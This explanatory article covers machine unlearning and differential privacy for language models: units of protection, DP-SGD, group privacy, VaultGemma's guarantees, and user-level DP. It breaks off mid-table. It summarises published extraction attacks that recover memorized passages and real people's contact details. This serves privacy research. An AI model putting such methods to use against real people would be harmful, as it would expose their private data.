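# Choosing the Unit of Protection When Removing Knowledge Spread Across Many Documents

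## What removing data from a trained model means

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called its corpus. Some of those documents contain things that somebody later wants removed from the model, such as a private fact about a person or instructions for something dangerous. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen data from a model after training. Differential privacy (DP) is applied during training and bounds how much any one piece of data can affect the result. Both guarantees apply to a specific body of data, called the unit of protection, whose presence or absence should make little difference to the model. That unit may be one document, everything one person wrote, or every document that carries a certain idea, and a guarantee for one of these can provide very little protection for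 another.

Much of the demand for removing data from trained models comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on that data, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this interpretation is still disputed.

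### From documents to parameters

Training starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which may be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. The developer groups the tokens into examples, an example being one item that the training algorithm processes. At each position in an example the model gives every possible next token a probability, on the basis of the tokens before it. In the notation of *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022), the loss for a text w₁, …, wₙ is

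L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is low when those probabilities are high. Training works through the corpus in batches, and after each batch it shifts the parameters a little in a direction that lowers the loss.

A training example may contain part of a document or several documents. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report on a model of that name, describes a corpus of 13 trillion tokens that the team cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document ran over several sequences, while one sequence could hold several unrelated short documents. The team also sampled some sources more heavily than others, so a single document could enter the mixture up to seven times, and the model's privacy guarantee counts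 repeated sequences as separate units. A request to delete "a document" may therefore involve a fraction of one example or dozens of examples.

Deleting a row from a database leaves the other rows unchanged, but a model doesn't store its training examples separately. All the examples in a batch contribute to one update of the parameters, and each later update starts from where the earlier ones ended. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly locate a training example in the parameters and delete it. A developer can instead delete the document from the corpus and train a new model from scratch, but this discards all the earlier training. Even VaultGemma, a small model with one billion parameters, needed 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 examples, and was trained across 2,048 specialised chips.

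### The comparison with a changed corpus

Retraining a model for every removal request takes too much compute, but retraining still defines what removal means. A model is free of some data to the extent that it resembles one trained on the same corpus without that data.

Running a training algorithm A on a corpus D produces a model A(D). The algorithm starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same corpus will generally produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, which depends on the corpus. A difference between one model trained with a document and one trained without it may be due to chance, so the comparison should be between the distributions that the two corpora produce.

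The usual standard of closeness is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, define it for two distributions P and Q, with ε at least 0 and δ between 0 and 1. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event E,

P[E] ≤ e^ε · Q[E] + δ and Q[E] ≤ e^ε · P[E] + δ.

An event is any property that a trained model may or may not have, such as answering a certain question with a certain name. ε limits the ratio between an event's probabilities with and without a given sequence in the training data to e^ε, and δ allows a small additional difference in probability. VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an answer that has one chance in a million without the sequence has at most about 7.4 chances in a million with it. This bound is strong for a rare secret but much looser for a property with even odds, whose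 probability could rise from 50% to about 93%.

Neighbouring corpora are two corpora that differ by exactly one unit of protection. DP requires A(D) and A(D′) to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every neighbouring pair D and D′. The choice of neighbours alone determines whether the guarantee applies to documents or to people. According to Ganesh and colleagues, this choice fixes the "unit of privacy" and therefore the strength of the protection at a given ε and δ. In *event-level privacy*, as defined in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, neighbours differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. An email service might instead let them differ in every email that Alice sent, or in every email that she sent or received. At the same ε, each of these is a stronger guarantee than the one before.

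Unlearning makes the comparison after the fact. Someone hands over a forget set S, the examples to remove, and the yardstick is the retrained reference A(D∖S), the model that training from scratch without S would have produced. An unlearning algorithm U takes the existing model and the forget set and returns a new model. In exact unlearning, which *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines for a single data point and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, for a whole forget set, the new model must have the same distribution as the retrained reference. The approximate version requires only that

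U(A(D), S, D) and A(D∖S) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

Yoon and colleagues accept other measures of distance but no other baseline. A method that only trains the model to refuse questions about S may be useful, but they think it needs a different name.

If a model has a DP guarantee for single examples, a request to delete one example requires no work, because the existing model is already within the bound. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues make this observation in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) and add that the bound weakens for larger forget sets (group privacy).

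Data attribution, the study of which training data are responsible for a given behaviour, measures the same difference instead of bounding it. For a measurement m, such as the loss on a test question, the influence of an example z is m(A(D)) − m(A(D∖{z})), averaged over training runs. The formula extends to groups of examples. Because retraining takes so much compute, most methods estimate this quantity with influence scores. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, uses unlearning to make one model for each group of training data, with that group unlearned, and compares each of these with the full model on the image in question. *MAGIC* (2025) explains that attribution normally predicts how a new model would behave on average after training on the changed corpus, not how a particular existing model would have turned out.

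Removal in this sense takes away only the knowledge that the deleted examples added to the rest of the data, so the retrained reference often keeps more than people expect. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a shape classifier whose forget set contains two circles and a star. After retraining without them, the model still classifies the circles correctly because several other circles remain, but it fails on the star because there were fewer other stars.

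Perfect retraining does not protect everyone either. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, if a curator publishes an updated result after each deletion request, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct essentially all the training data. The proof applies to every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies.

### Alice's surgery and the six-step process

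Suppose that Alice has had surgery, and that 40 documents in a corpus mention or imply it. She wrote 10 of them. In another 20, other people mention the surgery explicitly, as in a sample email from Ganesh and colleagues whose sender hopes the recipient is recovering well from an operation. The last 10 only imply it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a divorce to show how such texts arise. Alice tells Bob about the divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Bob also asks Alice about custody of the children, which implies the divorce without mentioning it. If each document counts as one example, Alice's 40 documents are the full set of examples in the corpus that carry the information.

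If one document is deleted, a reference model retrained without it still learns from the other 39, so an example-level guarantee, which protects a single example, is of little use to her. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge this limit in *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's announcement of the model. They write that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but will in general be able to provide it if many sequences contain relevant information.

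Deleting everything Alice wrote corresponds to a user-level guarantee. It leaves 30 documents, 20 of which state the fact, so a model can still learn about the surgery from what her friends wrote.

Only deleting all 40, a concept-level removal, yields a retrained reference model that was never trained on information about the surgery. Finding all 40 is hard, because a search for her name together with the word "surgery" might catch most of the explicit mentions but would miss nearly all of the 10 that only imply it. The scope of a deletion request can also be unclear. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request about photographs should cover only pictures of the person alone, or also family photos and pictures in which the person stands in the background. Even after complete deletion, a model can still make a good guess. In another of their examples, a user gives a retrained model some public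 facts about a person, and the model infers that person's health status from what it learned about similar people.

The other case is a restricted six-step technical process, left unspecified here. A different set of papers describes each step, and no paper describes the whole process. Learning the process requires all six steps, whereas any one of the 30 explicit documents is enough to reveal Alice's surgery.

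Deleting one paper has little effect if other papers describe the same step. Deleting one author's papers shrinks one or more of the sets, but it removes a step only if that author wrote every paper on it. Deleting all six sets would remove the process from the corpus, but it would also remove many papers that are mostly ordinary science with ordinary uses. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum already contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without high-school chemistry. Yoon and colleagues see a policy choice in such requests. Until someone decides whether the target is only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry, the full set to delete is undefined.

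Unlike Alice, a developer could delete less by removing every paper on just one of the six steps, which would break the chain there. Whether it stays broken depends on whether the model can work out the missing step from everything else it has learned. It also depends on the user, because someone who already knows the deleted step can type it into the prompt, and someone who lacks only one of the other five can still get that one from the model.

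### Use, reproduction and knowledge

People who ask for removal may want any of several things, and success at one of them is poor evidence of success at another.

One aim is to hide the fact that a text was in the corpus. An attacker using membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Brown and colleagues point out that if a model was trained on clinical records, membership alone could reveal a patient's disease. DP and unlearning address this aim most directly, since an attacker can hardly detect a text that makes almost no difference to the model.

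Another aim is to stop the model from reproducing the text. Researchers have extracted a person's full name, address and phone number from the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The VaultGemma team tested for reproduction by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with at most 10% of the text edited. They detected no reproduction across roughly a million samples, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some. A developer can also block reproduction by filtering the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues classify this as suppression, because the filter leaves the text's influence on the parameters unchanged.

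Alice presumably wants the model to hold no information about her surgery, however it is worded. VaultGemma shows how much this differs from preventing the model from reproducing documents. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without DP, and 6.00 for GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports FactScore, roughly the percentage of a model's factual statements that a reference source supports. On topics in AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2 and Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9. VaultGemma contains less factual knowledge, though the two models also differ in training data and design, so DP need not account for the whole gap. But it still clearly contains many facts, even though it has no detectable ability to recite the documents they came from.

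Benchmarks for unlearning sometimes test these aims separately. MUSE, as Yoon and colleagues describe it, scores privacy leakage by comparing membership inference on the unlearned model with the same attack on the retrained reference. Its scores for verbatim text and for knowledge instead measure the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, and they count less overlap as better, which can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a developer receives Alice's own 10 documents as the forget set. The retrained reference could still report her surgery, having learned of it from the other 30. A model that refuses every question about Alice would get the better score, even though it is further from the retrained reference. It would probably suit her better too, but the refusal might itself suggest to a curious user that there is something to find.

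The opposite failure is also possible with the six-step process. A membership test may find no trace of the deleted papers while the model can still explain every step from the papers that remain. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore reject such tests as a check on whether dangerous behaviour has been removed.

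## Protecting one training example

The usual way to train a neural network with a guarantee for single examples is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave the method its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. In ordinary training, each example in a batch has a gradient, a list of numbers (one per parameter) giving the direction of parameter change that would raise the example's loss fastest. Training averages these gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. DP-SGD limits how much one unusual example can contribute to the average, which ordinary training does not.

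### DP-SGD step by step

Each update has five steps.

1. Draw a batch at random. Each example in the corpus enters it independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If gᵢ is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, divide by the expected batch size B, and move the parameters: θ ← θ − (η/B)·(Σᵢ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)). Here η sets the size of the step, and σ, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise.
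5. Add the privacy cost of the update to a running total.

To see why this bounds the influence of one example, suppose two training runs start an update from the same parameters, but their corpora differ only in one email from Alice. If the batch does not include the email, both runs compute the same sum of gradients. If it does, the sums differ by a vector of length at most C, whatever the email contains. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, so anyone trying to tell whether the email was in the corpus must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. C cancels out, so the guarantee depends only on σ, q and the number of updates.

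*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that developers must clip each example's gradient before averaging. Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and according to Abadi and colleagues, clipping the average is usually enough for those purposes. It is not enough for privacy, because one email with an enormous gradient could still determine the direction of the clipped average. Clipping each gradient separately slows training, because computing the gradients of single examples is the slowest part of DP-SGD, and many software libraries do not readily provide them.

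The *VaultGemma* report gives a noise multiplier of about 0.614, so one sequence can shift an update by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. The noise alone would protect a sequence poorly, and much of the protection comes from random sampling. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. At 518,000 sequences per batch, a given sequence enters roughly four of the 100,000 updates, and an attacker does not know which ones.

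The model can still learn because the sum of the clipped gradients grows with the batch while the noise stays the same size. Patterns shared by many of the half a million sequences add up across their gradients, while a pattern found in only one sequence contributes a gradient of length C at most. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) therefore predicts a model's loss from its size, the number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* recommends training a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than one would without DP.

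The last step, accounting, lets one prove a much stronger privacy guarantee without changing the model. Every update that uses the data adds to the privacy loss, but summing the ε of each update gives a total far above the true one. Abadi and colleagues work through a run of 10,000 updates with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and their own method, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail, gave 1.26. This lowers the ratio e^ε from about 11,000 to 3.5 for the same training run. The VaultGemma team used a later method of the same kind, which Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *How to DP-fy Your Data* often gives the tightest known bounds.

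The resulting guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters and the rest of the corpus. It also holds whatever people later do to the model, as long as they don't go back to the original data, so no prompt can get around it.

How much differential privacy protects a secret depends on how easily someone could have guessed it anyway. Let κ be the probability of guessing it from everything else, including the rest of the corpus. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that an attacker with access to the model succeeds with probability at most e^ε·κ + δ. For a random ten-digit number in one VaultGemma sequence, this raises the odds from one in 10 billion to at most about one in 1.2 billion. For a yes-or-no question such as whether Alice has had surgery, where a guess might be right one time in ten, the limit is 74%. This limit covers the worst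 case over all possible algorithms, and a real model probably stays far below it. But if 39 other documents in the corpus mention or imply the surgery, κ is much higher than one in ten. Someone who has those documents hardly needs to guess, and the theorem no longer limits their chance of success.

### From one sequence to several

A guarantee for one example does imply something about several. Suppose that k examples carry a secret, and remove them from the corpus one at a time. Write P₀ for the distribution of models trained with all of them, P₁ for the distribution with one removed, and so on to Pₖ. Each corpus is a neighbour of the next, so for any event E,

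P₀[E] ≤ e^ε · P₁[E] + δ.

The same inequality applies to P₁[E]. Substituting it gives P₀[E] ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂[E] + (1 + e^ε)·δ, and after k such steps

P₀[E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pₖ[E] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))·δ.

The bracket has k terms, and the last is the largest. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one example therefore implies a (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ) guarantee for k examples, a property called group privacy.

The formula gives the values below for VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The last column applies Che and colleagues' theorem to a random ten-digit number that appears in all k sequences and nowhere else.

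| Sequences (k) | Largest ratio, e^(2k) | Added probability, k·e^(2(k−1))·δ | Ceiling for recovering the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 140 million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 260,000 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00013 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.07 | 1 in 8 |
| 12 | 26 billion | 4.7 | none |

No probability exceeds 1, so at 12 sequences the bound excludes nothing. The exact cut-off depends slightly on rounding. It is 13 with the full sum in the bracket, and 11 with the slightly looser textbook version that *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) quotes. For secrets that are easier to guess than a ten-digit number, the protection ends at fewer sequences. If the chance of guessing the answer is one in a million, the bound excludes almost nothing at seven sequences.

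This conversion is pessimistic because it has to hold for every algorithm with the same ε and δ. In DP-SGD, the k examples enter batches at random and seldom all together. Ganesh computes the total privacy loss from the number of them in each batch, which follows a binomial distribution, using a mathematical tool from *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023). In a test with 2,000 updates, q = 0.01 and δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, ε grew almost in proportion to k, even for k near 50. Under the general conversion it grew exponentially, and at σ = 1 a standard software package returned an infinite ε for nine or more examples.

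The same calculation for VaultGemma would keep δ tiny at 12 sequences and beyond, so the guarantee would weaken gradually rather than stop, but it could still be weak. If ε grew in proportion to the number of sequences, it would be 20 for ten sequences. That allows a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, which is a meaningful limit only for secrets about as hard to guess as a long random number. VaultGemma's training sampled each sequence far less often than Ganesh's test did, so its true ε for ten sequences may well be lower.

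Che and colleagues tighten the bound in another way. For any score between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model has learned a text, they calculate the most that k copies of the text can raise the average score. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and two copies, the simple conversion allows a rise of 0.762, while the exact maximum is 0.632. At ε = 2, their formula for an even number of copies, 1 − e^(−kε/2), gives 0.865 for two copies and 0.99995 for ten. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the guarantee for each single copy and still learn a text almost perfectly from ten copies. Better mathematics cannot rule this out, although it can show that a particular training run is safer than the worst case.

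### What counts as one sequence in VaultGemma

VaultGemma's guarantee compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. Ponomareva and colleagues regard this as comparable to adding or removing an example. Swapping one example for another is a bigger change, and a guarantee against swaps at the same ε is about twice as strong.

Packing documents into sequences affects short and long texts differently. If Alice mentions her surgery in a 200-token email, the email shares a sequence with unrelated texts, and the full guarantee covers that whole sequence. If she writes a 5,000-word essay about the surgery, the essay takes up about seven sequences, and if every part mentions the operation, the row for k = 7 applies to that single essay. Some documents were also sampled repeatedly, which can multiply the number of sequences again, although for most sources a document entered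 the mixture fewer than three times. A scientific paper of 8,000 words, such as one on a step of the six-step process, fills about 11 sequences, so the simple bound guarantees almost nothing for a fact that recurs throughout one such paper.

Google's model card describes the guarantee more loosely, as protecting "individual examples in the training set", which readers could easily take to mean documents. The company's announcement is clearer. It acknowledges that the model can learn facts from many sequences, and it recommends user-level DP wherever data map clearly to users. VaultGemma's mixture of web pages, code and articles has no such mapping.

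### Testing for text that occurs many times

Google's own test found no reproduction in about a million samples. If those samples were random, we can be 95% confident that the model completes fewer than about three in a million such passages. Filtering cannot explain the result, because Google applied the same personal-information filters to Gemma 2's training corpus, and Gemma 2 did reproduce some text.

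But the team drew its samples uniformly, and most passages in a large corpus probably occur once or a few times. In 2026 Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that such a sample largely misses the text a model is most likely to have memorized. They instead tested VaultGemma on frequent text, using passages from a benchmark built on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each 100-token passage occurs at least five times in the Pile. Its first 50 tokens have only one continuation anywhere in the collection, and that continuation is neither a repetitive string nor already contained in the prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokenizer, 14,460 passages remained.

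Given the first half, VaultGemma produced the second half exactly for 7.6% of the passages, or about 1,100 of them. The rate was 10.9% for Gemma2-2b, which was trained on the same data mixture without DP, and 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model of about VaultGemma's size. When Diwan and colleagues accepted completions with up to 10% of the tokens changed, VaultGemma reached 12.7% and Gemma2-2b 17.1%. Five attempts per passage raised the two models' exact rates by similar proportions, to 9.8% and 13.6%. With a longer continuation of 75 tokens, VaultGemma completed 4.3% of the passages.

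DP seems to have reduced the reproduction of frequent text by roughly 30%, though neither comparison isolates its effect. Gemma2-2b has twice as many parameters as the DP-trained model, and larger models memorize more. Llama-3.2-1B was trained on different data.

A bigger limitation is that Diwan and colleagues counted occurrences in the Pile because they had no access to VaultGemma's corpus. A licence notice or a piece of standard code that occurs five times in the Pile may occur thousands of times in VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens, and other passages may be missing from them. The experiment therefore cannot show how many copies VaultGemma needed. A correct completion also does not prove that the model trained on the passage, since models sometimes complete text that did not appear verbatim in their corpus.

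Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 short prompts that combined common first names with phrases inviting contact details. Two answers contained details that matched real people. This is weak evidence of memorization, because nobody can confirm it without the corpus, and the researchers do not treat the result as calibrated evidence. Some matches could also arise by chance, because common names and standard address formats are easy to guess.

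None of this contradicts the guarantee. If a passage occurs in 1,000 sequences and the model recites it perfectly, a model trained with 999 of them would almost certainly recite it too. A guarantee for single sequences covers only the comparison between those two models. To refute it, a researcher would have to show that one sequence made a large difference to the model's behaviour. Che and colleagues make this precise by counting a successful extraction against a DP claim only if the secret was hard enough to guess from everything else, including the rest of the corpus. Text with many copies fails this condition by definition. Diwan and colleagues agree that the guarantee never covered their attack, which they present as a test of practical risk.

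The two tests are also compatible, because Google mostly sampled text for which the guarantee is strong and found nothing, while Diwan and colleagues chose passages for which it is weak or empty. The result on frequent text is more relevant to Alice, but her 40 documents describe the surgery in different words, and the test covered only verbatim copies.

### When the bound runs out

An empty bound does not show that a model leaks. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested for leaks by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a data set for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. They repeated each one between 1 and 50 times. Then they gave the model the text before each address or number and checked whether its answer contained the planted item.

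Without DP, repetition greatly increased the share of secrets that the models produced. Gemma-2-2B produced 46.9% of the secrets it had seen five times and 88.1% of those it had seen ten times. Because these were different secrets, the researchers also tested the same 50 secrets at every frequency on this model, and recovery rose from 0% at one copy to 98% at 50 copies. VaultGemma, fine-tuned without DP, produced 45.8% of the secrets it had seen 50 times. Its original guarantee covers only its pretraining corpus, so it does not protect data added later.

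Noor and colleagues then fine-tuned the same four models with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, treating each copy of a secret as a separate example. At these values, the simple group bound gives no guarantee for secrets with four or more copies. Yet across three runs of each model, the attack recovered none of 9,600 secrets, even at 50 copies, and ten random attempts per secret also recovered none. Clipping without noise did not prevent recovery, and on Gemma-3-1B it raised the recovery rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

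This is good evidence that real training can be much safer than the group bound suggests, but it comes from fairly simple attacks on models of one to two billion parameters, fine-tuned by training only a small set of added parameters. The private models had also learned much less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.3% with clipping alone to 73.8% with DP. VaultGemma fell from 63.9% to 32.4%, about what random guessing would score with three possible answers. A model that has learned so little from its fine-tuning data has little to leak, so some of the zeros may reflect weak learning in general.

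The same effect appears with facts that nobody wants to hide. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes fine-tuning the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. The researchers deliberately included several articles that mentioned the same AI products, so that facts about those products did not have to depend on a single 512-token sequence. Without DP, the articles supported an average of 37.7% of the model's statements on these topics. At ε = 8 the figure was 31.6%, no better than the 32.9% for a model that had not been trained on the articles. Further experiments varied how often a fact occurred. A model trained with DP needed several occurrences to learn the fact at all, and under stricter privacy settings it failed to learn it even at the highest frequencies tested.

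DP-SGD cannot distinguish private facts from public ones. Enough noise to prevent a model from learning about Alice's surgery from 40 documents would probably also prevent it from learning most other facts that appear in only 40 documents.

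## Protecting everything one user contributed

A fact can appear in 40 documents because 40 people each wrote about it or because one person wrote about it 40 times. DP-SGD on single examples treats both cases alike. A developer who knows who wrote each document can instead limit each author's influence, so that the model learns facts many people wrote about but very little of what only one person wrote about.

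In user-level DP, two corpora are neighbours if they differ only in that one contains all of some user's examples and the other contains none. ε and δ keep their meaning. The bound now covers all 10 documents that Alice wrote herself, and it would be equally strong if she had written 10,000.

Under an example-level guarantee, people who write more get less protection. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used about 240,000 training records from emails at the energy company Enron. The median sender had two records, the average was 13, and the most prolific sender had 5,049. If ε is 1 for a single record, simple group privacy gives the median sender ε = 2 and the most prolific one ε = 5,049, which is effectively no protection. One person's texts also tend to share vocabulary and subjects. In *Fine-Tuning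 Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) warn that this may let an attacker detect that a user contributed to the training data even under example-level DP.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) brought user-level DP to language models in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. They wanted to predict the next word on a phone keyboard, where one person may type the same sensitive phrase many times and contribute thousands of examples. Using group privacy to turn an example-level guarantee into a useful user-level one would have required far too much noise, so they changed the training algorithm. In each round, the new algorithm picks users at random, trains a copy of the model on each user's text, clips the resulting change in the parameters, averages the changes and adds noise.

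On data from 763,430 users, a model trained without DP predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time. The private model matched this accuracy with ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, but it needed about 60 times as much computation, mostly because each round used about 5,000 users instead of 100. An ε of 4.6 still allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 100. With 100 million users, each person would take part in far fewer rounds, so the same training run would have an ε of about 1.2, which allows a factor of roughly 3.

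### Sampling examples or sampling users

There are two common ways to train with user-level DP in a data centre, and they differ in what the algorithm draws at random.

In *example sampling*, the developer first keeps at most k examples from each user, a step called contribution bounding, and then runs ordinary DP-SGD on those examples. If all k of Alice's examples land in the same batch, they can shift the sum of gradients by up to k times the clipping limit C, so the algorithm needs more noise than it would to protect single examples. Charles and colleagues calculate the required noise with Ganesh's binomial method for groups of examples. They prove that the result is exact for the worst case, so a loose noise calculation would not explain poor results from example sampling.

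In *user sampling*, the algorithm draws users instead of examples. It averages the gradients of up to G examples from each chosen user, clips each average to length at most C, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped averages. Alice can shift the sum by at most C, however much she wrote. The privacy accounting is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with users in place of examples.

User sampling might look like the obvious choice, but it processes several examples per person, so a fixed amount of computation covers fewer people. Suppose each update can afford B gradients. Example sampling spreads its noise over B examples, while user sampling spreads it over only B/G users. Write σ_E and σ_U for the two noise multipliers and C_E and C_U for the clipping limits. Charles and colleagues show that user sampling adds less noise to an update when

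G · σ_U · C_U < σ_E · C_E.

The amount of noise needed depends heavily on how varied each person's writing is. If all of Alice's gradients point in the same direction, their average is as long as each of them, and C_U can't be smaller than C_E without losing information. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average of G gradients is shorter by a factor of about √G. The developer can then lower C_U by the same factor, which also reduces the noise.

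### What the 2024 experiments found

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the model's number of equally likely options for the next token. Lower perplexity is better. Each method had its own best settings.

| ε | Enron, example sampling | Enron, user sampling | BookSum, example sampling | BookSum, user sampling |
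|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User sampling performed better in seven of the eight comparisons, but by tiny margins. Without DP, the model reached a perplexity of about 19 on Enron, so DP raised perplexity by far more than the gap between the methods. Part of the gap between the methods may come from the implementation, which repeated the records of users who had fewer than k records.

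The cap on each user's records mattered more. Chua and colleagues tested example sampling on Enron at ε = 1 with randomly chosen records. A cap of five records per user gave a perplexity of 34.26, compared with 35.67 for a cap of two and 35.23 for a cap of ten. A low cap discards text, while a high cap requires more noise for everyone, including the many senders with only one or two records. At ε = 8, where less noise is needed, a cap of ten gave the best result of the three.

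They also examined an algorithm with the best known theoretical guarantees, which adds less noise when different users' gradients are close together. The algorithm helped only when the distance between those gradients was below about a tenth of the clipping limit. In the two data sets, the distance was about equal to the limit, so the theoretical advantage disappeared.

Charles and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a model of 350 million parameters. They used two data sets. Stack Overflow, from the question-and-answer site for programmers, had 136 million examples from 342,477 users. CC-News had 708,241 examples of news text from 8,759 web domains, each treated as a user. They tested ε from 1 to 64 on Stack Overflow and from 1 to 32 on CC-News, with equal computation for both methods. User sampling did at least as well as the other method in every setting on Stack Overflow, and did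 better in many settings, but not all, on CC-News. Its advantage was generally largest at low ε and with plenty of computation. Both methods always did better than the model without fine-tuning.

A good cap for example sampling was close to the median number of examples per user, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News. For user sampling, it was better to add more users to each batch before taking more text from each user. With a similar amount of computation, 4,096 users with 64 examples each gave a lower loss than the 1,000 users with 256 each used in earlier research on phones.

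These ε values are useful for comparing methods but are not guarantees for the trained models. The privacy calculation assumed independent random sampling, but the training runs shuffled the data, which can give weaker privacy. For CC-News, it also assumed ten times as many web domains as the data set contained.

### Which method to use since then

User sampling is still the usual recommendation, though later summaries of the evidence disagree about how it performs under strict privacy. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, write that it did worse than example sampling on CC-News when they wanted more privacy or used little computation. The same team's 2024 paper reports that user sampling did better under strict privacy, and it is probably the better guide because it plots the results at each ε. Both support example sampling when computation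 is scarce. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, also supports example sampling when each user has only a few examples, because there is little to average.

With either method, the supply of users can run out long before the supply of text. According to an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, the paper's predictions best fit user-level DP with a fixed number of users who each have endless text. The experiments used each example at most once, but private training at the recommended batch sizes would go through the data several times. Users with endless text can take part repeatedly without repeating any examples. The "data budget" in those laws is then the number of users, and a million more emails from the same senders wouldn't increase it.

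Ponomareva and colleagues recommend user-level or larger units whenever possible, but they estimate that DP fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. A large company may have that many users, but a group of hospitals will not have enough units if each hospital counts as one. Some developers protect smaller units, such as everything one user wrote in a month, but a secret that Alice mentions every month for a year would then be spread over 12 units.

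### Emails that belong to several people

So far each example has had one owner. Suppose Bob emails Alice to ask how she is recovering from surgery. If the developer counts the email as Bob's alone, protecting everything Alice wrote does not protect this mention of her surgery. Ganesh and colleagues therefore let an email belong to its sender and all its recipients.

They describe such a corpus as a hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, each edge joins two nodes, while in a hypergraph an edge can join any number. Here the nodes are people and each edge is an email. Their example has four people, A, B, C and D, who can be called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana, and five emails:

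- Email 1: Alice and Bob
- Email 2: Alice, Bob and Charlie
- Email 3: Bob and Dana
- Email 4: Charlie and Bob
- Email 5: Dana and Charlie

At the same ε and δ, three definitions of neighbouring corpora give Alice three different promises.

| Guarantee | How neighbouring corpora may differ | What the curator can promise Alice |
|---|---|---|
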